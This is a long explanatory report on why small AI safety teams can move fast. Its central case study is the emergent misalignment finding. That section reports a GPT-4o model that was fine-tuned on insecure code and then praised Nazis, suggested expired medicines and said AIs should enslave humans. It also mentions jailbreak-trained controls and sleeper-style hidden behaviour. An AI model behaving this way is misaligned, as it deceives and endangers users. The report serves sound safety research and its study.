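# What lets very small AI safety teams move fast

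## Small safety teams and what counts as fast

AI safety research studies how to stop AI systems from doing serious harm that their makers did not intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers test whether a model will deceive its users, look inside a model to see how it reaches an answer, or change its training to see how its behaviour changes. Some design ways to supervise a model that might be working against its supervisors. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) limits its scope to technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. That excludes law and policy, which others in the field work on full time, and deliberate misuse of AI.

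Several widely noticed results in AI safety came from teams of a few people who rented or downloaded the models they studied, while companies with thousands of employees and far more computing power worked on the same problems. It would be useful to know what made the small teams fast, and whether someone with a modest budget could deliberately recreate those conditions. People disagree about the causes partly because they mean different things by "small" and "fast".

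### Who does safety research

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has only about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. Part of that rise is real growth and part comes from a longer list of organisations, so it is only roughly right to say that the field doubled in three years.

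Some of these people work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The 2025 count, which covers only teams that work on safety full time, includes 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The author estimated these numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and describes them as an intuitive guess. Readers of the post objected that they were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team above 40.

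The size of the field depends a lot on who counts as working on safety. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on nudging existing models towards better behaviour, mostly in the labs' ordinary training teams. Including them all would nearly double the technical field. On any narrower definition, the labs have a few hundred safety staff at most. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writes that this group "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Arb Research's figures for the safety share of all staff at five large AI companies range from under 1% to under 5%.

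Those are small parts of very large organisations. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In a hiring post, Google DeepMind told applicants that its frontier models and computing power allow safety research that would be hard to do outside a frontier lab. The work also shifts towards the company's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that their DeepMind safety team now focuses more on "landing things in production", which means getting safety methods into the systems that Google runs.

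Around 125 of the 600 people in the 2025 count work at universities, in 14 groups. Most groups centre on one professor and have three to 15 people. The largest, Stanford's safety centre, has 20.

Governments joined the field more recently. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before their release. It had 50 technical researchers in the 2025 count. The institute may have grown since then, or the count may have left out staff who work on cyber attacks and other misuse, which a strict definition of safety would exclude.

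The next group is the independent organisations, many of them non-profits. METR (31 people in the count) and Apollo Research (19) specialise in testing what models can do and how they behave. Redwood Research (10) works on keeping an untrustworthy model under control. Fellowships bring newcomers into all of these places. They pay and house researchers for a few months while a mentor supervises their project.

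### What makes a team small

In this report, a small team is about two to eight people who take one research project from idea to publication under one research lead. The lead decides which questions the team pursues and when to drop them.

By headcount, such groups are the normal case in AI safety. Of the 66 active technical organisations in the 2025 table, 37 have between two and eight full-time equivalents. Together those 37 employ 151 people, a quarter of the total. So more than half of the field's organisations are small, while most of its researchers work somewhere bigger. Some examples, with sizes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*:

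- Truthful AI, which Owain Evans leads, has three people and studies the behaviour of language models, the kind of AI model that reads and writes text.
- Geodesic has four and works on monitoring the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer.
- Palisade Research, with six, works on AI security.
- Timaeus has eight and works on interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model.

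Organisations and teams are different units. An organisation of eight people might run three projects with three leads, while a company of 5,000 can contain a small team of four who share an office, answer to one person and publish together. Such a team's papers often have outside co-authors, so the number of people who did the work can't be determined from the payroll or the author list alone. Comparing Truthful AI with Anthropic compares a team with a company. It would be fairer to compare Truthful AI with a team of similar size inside Anthropic.

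### How outsiders get hold of a model

None of these teams could afford to train a leading AI model from scratch. They work on models that other people have trained, using a few standard methods.

A language model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its internal computations and change it.

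Most frontier labs keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's program send questions to a model on the provider's computers and collect the answers. The provider charges by the amount of text. Someone with a credit card and no special hardware can put thousands of test questions to a very capable model in an afternoon. However, they see only what the model writes, and the provider can change or withdraw the model halfway through a project.

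An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The team runs it on its own machines or, more often, rented ones. The team can read the model's internal activity while it answers, edit the weights, and keep an exact copy so that someone else can repeat the experiment years later. But the team has to do the engineering itself, and the best open-weight models have tended to lag behind the best private ones.

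Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset to change its behaviour. The original training of a large model takes months and a great deal of money, while fine-tuning may need only a few thousand examples and a few hours. A business might fine-tune a model on its past replies to customers to teach it the house style. A safety researcher might use deliberately bad examples to find out what else changes. That kind of experiment revealed emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad task can make it misbehave much more widely.

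A team can fine-tune an open-weight model itself, or pay a service to run the fine-tuning and supply only the data and settings or code. Some providers offer this service for their private models, so an outside team can alter a model without ever seeing its weights and study the result through the API.

### Four ways to be fast

When people call a research team fast, they could have any of four things in mind.

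One measure of speed is the time from idea to first result. It runs from when somebody states the question to the first measurement that could change the team's mind about the answer. Failed ideas also have a first result, and reaching it early is very valuable.

Another measure of speed is the time from result to publication, which includes checks, follow-up experiments, writing and any approval the team needs. Publication can mean a journal article or a blog post, and that choice alone can change the time by months.

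The number of experiments per person per week is the easiest of the four measures to inflate, since a team can split one experiment into ten or run many pointless ones. It allows a fair comparison only between teams whose experiments are of similar size.

The last kind of speed is how soon after publication an outside group repeats the result, extends it or uses the method. This depends partly on people the team has never met, and it's closest to what a funder usually cares about. Arb Research is describing this kind of speed when it says that emergent misalignment "quickly led to a stream of exciting work". You can't tell from the remark how long the original experiments took.

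Simple arithmetic connects the experiment rate to the first result. Suppose an idea needs *N* experiments before it gives an answer, the team has *P* people, and each runs *R* experiments a week. Suppose also that the team has to wait *W* weeks before it can start, for money or permission or a turn on the computers. Then the time to the first result, in weeks, is roughly

*T* = *W* + *N* / (*P* × *R*)

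This assumes that people can run experiments in parallel, which they can't do when each experiment depends on the one before. It still shows that a team can get faster by waiting less, needing fewer experiments, adding people, or getting more done per person, though adding people may reduce how much each person gets done.

In a hypothetical case, two teams have the same idea on the same morning, and each needs 12 experiments to get an answer. One is an independent team of three people who each run two experiments a week. The other is a group of six inside a large company, where excellent software lets each person run ten a week.

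| | Independent team of three | Company group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Idea to first result | 2 weeks | 5 weeks and a day |
| First result to publication | 14 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Experiments per person per week | 2 | 10 |
| Publication to first outside follow-up | 10 months | 2 weeks |

The independent team starts at once and has its answer in 12 / (3 × 2) = 2 weeks. The company group waits five weeks for its turn on the computers, then does everything in one working day. So the team of three gets its answer well before the company group, despite having a fifth of the experiment rate. Then the team's leader gets absorbed in a new project, and the paper sits half-written for three months. The team publishes about sixteen weeks after the idea, without code or data, so outsiders can do little with the paper. The company group has colleagues who help with the writing. It publishes about eight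 weeks after the idea and releases everything the same day.

Small teams look fast in this example if we measure the first fortnight, but slow if we measure time to publication. The numbers are made up and could as easily have gone the other way, with a company review delaying the paper for months while the three outsiders posted theirs overnight. Any claim that a team was fast needs to include what was timed.

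### What might explain the speed

People who credit small teams with unusual speed point to these conditions:

- A strong research lead has research taste, the ability to pick questions and experiments that turn out to be worth the time before the results are in, so the team needs fewer experiments.
- With few people there is little coordination cost, the working time that goes into keeping everyone informed and in agreement instead of into the research.
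- Flexible money arrives quickly and lets the team change its question without asking the funder.
- A team with no product to launch doesn't lose its people to launches, and it escapes publication review, an organisation's internal check on what its researchers may publish and when.
- Cheap access to models through APIs, downloads and fine-tuning services removes the need for a large computing budget.
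- Short projects with a fixed end date force an early decision to continue, write up or drop the work.
- AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps such as writing and running code, raise the number of experiments each person can manage.
- Informal publication, as a forum post, blog post, thread or preprint, gets a result to readers before peer review or without it.

A founder or funder could try to copy each of these. Rival explanations offer much less to copy, and they're easy to forget when looking at a success.

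The obvious alternative explanation for their speed is luck. A single list has 37 small organisations, and there are many temporary teams besides, so a few would get a striking result quickly even if being small didn't help. People hear about those few but not about similar teams that failed, so drawing lessons from the successes alone is survivorship bias.

Long hours could also make a team look more efficient when output is counted by the week. Someone who works 70 hours a week will run 75% more experiments than a colleague who works 40, even if both run the same number per hour.

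Small teams may be fast because their members are unusually able. This could happen if strong researchers prefer small independent teams, or if funders only back small teams that have strong researchers. The same people might then have been just as fast inside a large company.

A small team may also have hidden support from larger organisations. A lab might give it free API credit or early access to a model. A fellowship may pay half of its members, and a senior researcher employed elsewhere may read every draft. Some of this support has its own staff. The 2025 table lists 18 full-time equivalents for Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses safety researchers from many organisations, and ten for the London Initiative for AI Safety and its related programmes. When a team of three has desks in such a building, its headcount leaves out the people who run the office and make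 introductions for the team.

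## How one small team found emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a useful case for checking a claim about speed, because the people who found it have described how it happened in unusual detail and the publication dates are public. The research began as a leftover from another paper.

### A failed experiment gets a second try

Owain Evans moved from Oxford to Berkeley in 2022 to start Truthful AI. By 2024 its researchers were testing whether a language model can describe habits it learned in fine-tuning, even if they are never mentioned in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes one test. The team trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on examples of people who preferred a 50% chance of $100 to a guaranteed $50. The examples didn't include words like "risk", but the trained model described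 its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

Jan Betley and his co-authors wrote this work up as *Tell Me About Yourself* and submitted it to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, by the 1 October 2024 deadline. They could have posted it online soon afterwards, but decided to strengthen it with more experiments.

Betley spent the first month on other things, then went back to an experiment that had failed because OpenAI's moderation system rejected the training file. The experiment was to train a model to write insecure code, meaning code with a flaw that a hacker could exploit, and see whether the model could report what it was doing. Betley tried again, and this time the fine-tuning worked.

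The model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 when asked. Betley also asked how aligned it was with human values, a question unrelated to the experiment, and the model gave itself only 40 out of 100.

Betley mentioned this to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology and a co-author. She suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, but it refused. They then asked it for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and one of its answers was clearly misaligned.

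Betley's short account on X, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025), makes the check sound like a deduction. Models describe their learned behaviour fairly well, and this one describes itself as misaligned, so perhaps it is. In his longer account, Betley says he doesn't know why he asked about alignment at all. The longer account is probably more accurate, because people rarely claim to have had less foresight than they did.

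### What the experiment showed

The training set had 6,000 short exchanges. In each one, a user who is apparently a beginner asks for simple code and gets code with a security flaw and no warning. For example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the function they get also lets anyone on the computer change the copy.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that, as expected, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But it also gave alarming answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, praised Nazis, and wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

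To measure this, the team asked the model eight open-ended questions many times each. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

The 20% depends heavily on the choice of questions. On a larger set, the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine. A later post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argues that the usual scoring method overestimates the effect because it counts some kinds of answer that aren't really emergent. Correcting for this might lower the 20%, but the same method gave close to zero for the comparison models, so the scoring is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

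Those comparison models are what turned a strange anecdote into a finding. The team trained them on control datasets, each of which changed one thing or tested a rival explanation:

- **Secure code.** The requests were the same but the replies had no flaws. The misalignment disappeared, so the flaws were essential.
- **Insecure code on request.** The replies still had flaws, but now the user asked for them, for instance to show to a computer security class. The misalignment mostly disappeared here too, although the code was just as bad.
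- **Jailbreaking.** Here the team trained the model to comply with harmful requests. The result was a model that would help with them but didn't show the same broad misalignment.

The second control was the most informative, and it led the team to hypothesize that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. Slipping a flaw into a beginner's program is malicious, and training on examples of this seems to shift the model towards malice in general. Evans told Quanta that the team doesn't have a full explanation.

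The third control also explains the napalm refusal. Models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests. If Betley and Sztyber-Betley had relied on that refusal alone, they would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

### Researchers didn't see it coming

Before releasing the paper, the team surveyed researchers who hadn't heard the results. The team asked them to judge how surprising each item would be on a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, with the real ones mixed in. Overall, the researchers found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

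Evans called it "a little survey" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. The survey can't precisely measure how surprising the result was, but its timing makes it better evidence than the many Twitter comments, posted after the release, from people who said they had expected the result all along.

Evans also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. Nobody had planned to test whether insecure code would make a model praise Nazis, so the discovery didn't come from a research lead picking the right question in advance. Research taste may have helped once the team had a strange result to look at.

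### Ways to miss it

Betley thinks the team was very lucky, and he has listed the points at which the discovery could have failed.

The team could have published *Tell Me About Yourself* without the extra experiments, or spent only a few weeks on them. The insecure-code experiment was low on Betley's list, so a short extension might never have reached it. The paper went online more than three months after the deadline, and Betley thinks the delay was necessary. This case fits poorly with the theory that fixed end dates make research faster.

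Betley could also have given up when OpenAI's system rejected the file, or the team could have used a smaller training set. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the effect is very weak, and they would quite likely have missed it.

Next came the question about human values, which Betley might easily not have asked, and Sztyber-Betley's suggestion to test whether the model really was misaligned. Even then, the model had to misbehave while they were looking. With the wording in the published paper, the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. At that rate the chance of at least one such answer in *n* tries is

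1 − 0.95^*n*

which is 23% for five tries and passes one half only at 14. Betley is sure that he didn't ask anything like 100 times. He doesn't remember the exact wording he used, so he may have been lucky with the samples or with the phrasing.

The choice of model also mattered. Betley says the team used GPT-4o instead of an open-weight model because the effect was much stronger in GPT-4o than in the best open model they tried, and because OpenAI's fine-tuning API was very convenient, which helps a lot in quickly changing and rerunning experiments. The team later tried the smaller, cheaper GPT-4o mini, which showed no misalignment unless they asked for answers as code. A team that started with the small model to save money would probably have missed the effect and moved on.

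Still, I wouldn't be right to call it all luck, and neither does Betley.

Someone else on the team might have asked the model the same questions. The group has also had a second accident. Evans told 80,000 Hours that they were trying to understand some other odd findings when they trained a model to answer with 19th-century names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. Two accidents in one group suggest that its members are good at noticing odd results, or that they train so many unusual models that they often get odd results. Another team could copy either habit. Evans would rather not depend on accidents, and ended a talk called *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) by asking whether researchers could learn to predict such behaviour in advance.

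### Eight authors, seven organisations

Truthful AI has about three staff, and only two of the paper's eight authors gave it as their affiliation, so the result was not the work of that team alone. The affiliations below come from the slides that Betley and colleagues showed at ICML, another large machine learning conference, and the roles come from the contribution statement in the Nature paper.

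| Author | Affiliation | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Betley | Truthful AI | Initial finding, experiments, writing |
| Daniel Tan | University College London | Experiments |
| Niels Warncke | Center on Long-Term Risk | Experiments, writing |
| Anna Sztyber-Betley | Warsaw University of Technology | Initial finding, experiments, writing |
| Xuchan Bao | University of Toronto | Experiments |
| Martín Soto | UK AI Security Institute | Discussion |
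| Nathan Labenz | Independent | Discussion |
| Owain Evans | Truthful AI and UC Berkeley | Supervision |

The group had eight people and one lead, so it only just fits this report's definition of a small team. It was partly a loose collaboration across seven organisations, and one member had no affiliation. Two people made the initial finding and five ran the experiments. The Nature version added a ninth author, Megha Srivastava of Stanford, who did much of the writing.

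The team also had support that its headcount doesn't reflect. Betley and colleagues thank Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, for hosting them. Tan did the work as part of the MATS fellowship, and a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, supported Betley and Evans. OpenAI, in whose model the team found the problem, gave them computing credits through a programme for outside researchers. An audience at Anthropic gave feedback.

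### How fast was it?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before October 2024 | OpenAI's system rejects the first insecure-code training file |
| 1 October 2024 | ICLR deadline for *Tell Me About Yourself* |
| November 2024 at the earliest | Betley returns to the insecure-code experiment |
| January 2025 | *Tell Me About Yourself* goes online |
| 25 February 2025 | The team posts *Emergent Misalignment* online |
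| 18 April 2025 | Nature receives the extended paper |
| 13–19 July 2025 | ICML takes place, with the original paper in its proceedings |
| 19 November 2025 | Nature accepts the extended paper |
| 14 January 2026 | Nature publishes it |

The time from idea to first result depends on which idea we count from. The team had thought of the insecure-code experiment before October 2024, then left the idea unused for at least a month. They asked whether the model was really misaligned only after seeing the low score, and a few typed prompts were enough for a first answer. In the formula from the previous section, *N* was tiny and *W* was most of the total.

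The team published the paper at most about 17 weeks after Betley saw the first misaligned answer, which can't have been much before November. In that time they built the control datasets, tested other models, ran the survey and wrote the paper. This is quick for a paper with so many controls.

Peer review took much longer. After the online posting, it took four and a half months for the conference paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), *Emergent Misalignment*, to appear, and nearly eleven months for the Nature paper. Part of that time went into new work, such as tracking how the misalignment develops during training. But at a workshop in April 2025, Evans called February "ancient history in AI times" and presented those new results, nine months before Nature published them.

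People outside the team can't work out how many experiments it ran per person per week, because papers don't record the hours people worked and leave out most of the unsuccessful runs. Any outside claim that this team had an unusually high experiment rate is therefore a guess.

The result was very fast by the last measure, the time from publication to outside follow-up. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, quoted the abstract the day the paper was posted. Outsiders had rebuilt the model by March, though the post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* interprets its behaviour as a loss of inhibition. By July the ICML slides listed two blog posts and four follow-up papers, one from Evans's own group.

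## Choosing the research lead

A small team needs somebody to decide what it works on, and that person's research taste is usually the first reason people give for the team's speed. A lead with good judgement could save the team weeks of work by avoiding some ideas that would fail and dropping others sooner. The team also wouldn't have to agree on every decision, because the lead would make it. The discovery of emergent misalignment gives this explanation little support, since it was a lucky accident and nobody picked the question with the answer in mind, but most projects don't begin that way.

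### How much time good judgement saves

Say an idea works with probability *p*, testing it takes *t* weeks, and the team tests one idea at a time. It will need 1/*p* tests on average before something works, so the expected time to a success is

*t* / *p*

If one idea in ten works and each test takes two weeks, a team needs 20 weeks on average to find an idea that works. By this arithmetic alone, a lead whose ideas work one time in five would help as much as a programmer who finishes each test in one week, since either would cut the average to ten weeks.

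Stopping early can save even more. Suppose the team needs the full *t* weeks to confirm a success but only *s* weeks to recognise a failure. There are (1 − *p*)/*p* failures on average before the first success, so the expected time becomes

*t* + *s* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Situation | Expected weeks to a success |
|---|---|
| One idea in ten works, two weeks per test | 20 |
| The lead's ideas work twice as often | 10 |
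| Each test takes half as long | 10 |
| The lead stops failures after half a week | 6.5 |
| The same, but the lead also stops half of the good ideas by mistake | 11.5 |

A research lead who throws away half of the good ideas still achieves much more than one who spends a full two weeks on every idea, but only if the team has plenty of other ideas that are about as good. Emergent misalignment was an exception, because it came out of an experiment that had already failed once and the next idea on the list would have been a poor replacement.

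Having one person decide saves less time in this example. If the team spent half a week agreeing on each idea before testing it, ten ideas would take five extra weeks.

Luck also makes results vary widely around these averages. With *p* = 0.1, a team has a 35% chance of no success after 20 weeks. If one lead's ideas work one time in ten and another's work one time in five, and their tests take equally long, the weaker lead will succeed first 29% of the time. One quick success is therefore weak evidence of a lead's taste.

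### What taste is and how people learn it

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors newcomers, defines research taste in *My research process* (2025) as the intuitions and judgement behind any research decision that has no obvious right answer. He doesn't think it is mystical or innate. It includes choosing a problem, telling an interesting anomaly from noise, and designing an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations. By this definition, Betley's team showed taste after all, because they followed up a strange self-rating that others might have ignored.

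Nanda thinks taste draws partly on gut feeling and partly on knowledge of how the systems work and what the field still needs to find out. He also includes conviction, which keeps people going through setbacks. But he warns that researchers generally become convinced of their ideas long before their intuitions are any good. This makes it harder to choose a lead, because conviction is probably the easiest of these qualities to see in an interview.

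People learn research taste slowly because they get little feedback on it. A researcher may find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months to learn whether the project was a good idea. Someone who does one project every six months gets eight such lessons in four years.

Nanda advises researchers to get more out of each lesson. Before asking a mentor which experiment to run, they should predict the answer and the reasons for it, then look closely at any difference from what the mentor says. Before starting a project, they should write down what they expect to happen, and afterwards work out whether a failure came from bad luck, poor execution or poor judgement. Reading papers helps too, though journals and conferences mostly publish successes.

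In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly separates taste from technique, which for an AI researcher includes programming and training models. He thinks taste is probably harder to develop.

### Running quick tests instead

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic who often works with outside collaborators, chooses projects in a way that seems to need less taste. In an interview with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni, Perez says that he sometimes starts from a problem and sometimes follows up whatever seems to be working. For example, he might wonder whether a model can tell that someone is testing it, and ask it a few questions to see if anything interesting comes back. This can take a day, a couple of hours or only a few messages. If the result looks promising, he writes up the day's experiments and why he cares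 about them, sends the document to colleagues, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue.

Perez has made the formula's *t* very small. A one-day test takes a fifth of a working week, so he could test ideas that work only once in a hundred tries and still average one success every 20 weeks. But success after one day only means the idea deserves more work. A paper on models with hidden bad behaviour that survives safety training had taken up much of Perez's previous six to twelve months.

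Perez has also published rough weights for what makes a strong collaborator on this kind of research. "Getting ideas to work quickly" counts for 70%, with 45 points for implementation speed and 25 for the ability to make things work. Driving the project's direction counts for 20%, half of it for day-to-day choices. His example of doing really well is discussing an idea one day and reporting the next whether it worked.

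Perez explains that he gives direction less weight for junior collaborators because he often sets it himself, so his weights don't show that execution matters more than taste. They mainly describe the people a lead should look for, and a team of five could use them to choose the four members other than the lead.

Perez's view of himself is better evidence for execution. He doesn't think he has particularly strong intuitions about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and he says he is less opinionated than others about which areas matter. But he also says being at Anthropic has helped him a lot, since the people around him are drawn to interesting problems, and he expects junior researchers to do worse with his approach unless they have a mentor. So he may get some of his taste from colleagues, which would be harder in an independent team of three.

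One reader of the interview called this way of choosing projects a "recipe for very mediocre projects". The reader expects it to produce publications reliably, but on topics where somebody else would have done something similar anyway. Perez replied that the disagreement probably depends on whether the field is short of good ideas or of people to carry them out. The objection also applies to the formula, which counts any success, even one that another team would have published a month later. If a funder cares about research that would not otherwise exist, a fast lead with ordinary ideas is worth less than *t*/*p* suggests.

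### Can anyone measure taste?

A test for taste would help in choosing a research lead. Several groups have built one, mostly to find out whether AI models have taste.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models can judge AI safety research proposals. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic, and used a model to turn them into questions and then into 135 new proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

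Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, the others had the same preference only 53% of the time, about what coin flips would give. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement across all levels of confidence was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers still felt strongly confident about after discussion.

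For the test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the same proposal as that researcher 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, but only 48% at low reasoning effort. No other model was clearly better than chance. Fable 5 was also the only model that did better with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

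The 77% makes human judgement look better than it is, because it covers only the pairs on which someone had a strong and settled opinion. Each researcher also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

A bigger problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures only agreement with an experienced researcher. The taste that speeds up a team is being right about what will work, and experienced researchers can be wrong about that. Researchers who judged the emergent misalignment experiments in advance found the real outcomes highly surprising, so a lead who had predicted those outcomes would have seemed to them to have poor judgment.

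Other tests use different proxies for being right. *TastyBench* used how fast a paper gathers citations, but says this measure may be flawed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The proposals covered similar tasks and methods to the published papers but rarely matched their concrete plans. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from a model rated them lower than the human papers, especially on their chance of success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared scored lowest. This is some evidence that pursuing ideas other researchers don't is usually a mistake, at least for these models.

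Models do far better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research tasks with clear scores. They only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each task to reach the same score, though the uncertainty is wide (a factor of 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks give quick feedback, so they cover the part of taste that Nanda thinks people learn fastest. A model could perhaps already help a team with that part, but the team's lead still has to choose the questions.

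The closest evidence on choosing people comes from the MATS fellowship, which in 2026 gave applicants an optional test of research taste that asked them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 applicants with the mentors' choices. When one applicant was ranked by a mentor and another was ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score about 63% of the time. MATS's general score for research, technical and personal skills did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost unrelated, so the taste test may measure something that the general score misses.

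I wouldn't hire a lead based on it, though. Mentors apparently saw the results, which could have influenced their choices, and nobody has yet compared the scores with the research the applicants later did. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored as well on average as those in the top category.

A candidate's records would probably be more useful than any of these tests. Someone who has kept the kind of research log Nanda recommends can show how many ideas they tried last year, what they expected from each, and how long they took to give up on the bad ones. These records give a rough estimate of their *p* and *t*. The sample is small, but it includes the failures that a list of publications leaves out.

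### Are good leads scarce?

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, thinks the field is held back more by a shortage of research leads than of junior researchers. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a short strategy memo, he argues that engineers and research contributors are fairly easy to train or hire. Programming bootcamps can teach many of them at once, because the courses rely on machine learning tutors rather than the few experienced safety researchers. A lead also needs their own view of what could go wrong with AI and how the research would help, partly because results in this field seldom prove a direction right or wrong.

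The memo's evidence is a handful of cases. Redwood Research shrank, partly because it couldn't find or train more research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety organisation, had a long hiring freeze but hired five people as soon as one new lead joined. Kidd also points out that people had founded few alignment organisations despite massive interest. This last point is now outdated, since the 2025 count found 66 active technical organisations.

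Kidd concludes that mentorship and a cohort of fellow researchers are the best way to produce leads. MATS offers both, so a funder should know that he has a stake in the answer, though this doesn't make him wrong.

More recent numbers fit his view. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, which had around 120 places and about 100 mentors. Plenty of people want to do this work under somebody else's direction. We can't tell how many of the rest would have been good, or whether MATS was short of mentors, money or desks. AI agents may make the shortage of leads worse, because they take over work that junior researchers used to do.

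### What it costs to depend on one person

Work that needs the lead's judgement has to wait until the lead is free. Perez thinks a one-hour weekly meeting plus messages is enough to supervise a good collaborator, so a lead with seven other people on the team would spend almost a full working day each week on those meetings alone. He also thinks a collaborator is doing really well if an hour is too short to discuss all their results. Hiring faster people therefore puts more pressure on the lead's time. Kidd makes a related argument that organisations should stay small because their vision gets diluted once they outgrow their capacity to manage research.

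People outside the team also make demands on a good lead's time. According to MATS, Owain Evans has mentored more than 30 junior researchers through its programme and others. Truthful AI benefits from this mentoring, for example through Daniel Tan's work on emergent misalignment.

A lead who doesn't need anyone's agreement can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another reader can catch such mistakes in a few minutes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how the experiments or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Two people could argue about those for weeks,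 so letting one person decide them saves a lot of time. A team can catch most of the mistakes and still save most of that time by having an outsider read the plan and leaving the decision to the lead, much as Perez does with his one-day write-ups.

The lead may also leave. I don't know of a study of how this affects AI safety teams, but there is related evidence from the life sciences. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measures how co-authors' output changed after 112 eminent scientists died early and unexpectedly. Adjusted for quality, it fell by 5 to 8% on average and stayed down. The drop depended more on whether the co-authors had worked on similar ideas to the scientist than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas mattered more than losing their laboratory.

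A 5 to 8% fall is small for the loss of a star, but those co-authors had academic posts of their own. In a team of three, the lead may have chosen every question and raised all the money, so the others could lose their project and their salaries in the same month. A lead who takes a job at a frontier lab, though, can usually still answer questions about a half-finished paper. The life sciences figure is probably a better guide to outside collaborators' losses than to the team's.

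## Deciding how many people to involve

A team of 20 would probably survive losing its lead, but a team of three might not. A larger team can also run more experiments at once. But everyone who joins takes up some of the others' time, so beyond some size a bigger team gets less done. People who say small teams are fast often assume this size is quite small.

### What an extra person costs

Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, argues that workers and months are interchangeable only when people can divide a task without talking to each other, as in picking cotton. In programming, the parts have to fit together. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of *n* people has

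*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs to keep in touch. Four people make six pairs, and eight people make 28.

Newcomers also need training from people who know the project. In Brooks's example, three people plan to finish a task in four months, but after two months they have done only the first month's work. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, so only two people do the planned work that month. The team also has to divide up the work again and do more testing, and it finishes as late as it would have without the newcomers. Brooks summarizes this as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," now known as Brooks's law, though he calls it an outrageous oversimplification.

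The law is about people who join late. A simple model shows what coordination does to a team that has its full size from the start. Suppose each person works 40 hours a week and loses one hour a week for every colleague. The team's useful hours are then

*n* × (40 − (*n* − 1))

| People | Pairs | Useful hours per person | Total useful hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 6 | 37 | 148 |
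| 10 | 45 | 31 | 310 |
| 20 | 190 | 21 | 420 |
| 30 | 435 | 11 | 330 |
| 40 | 780 | 1 | 40 |

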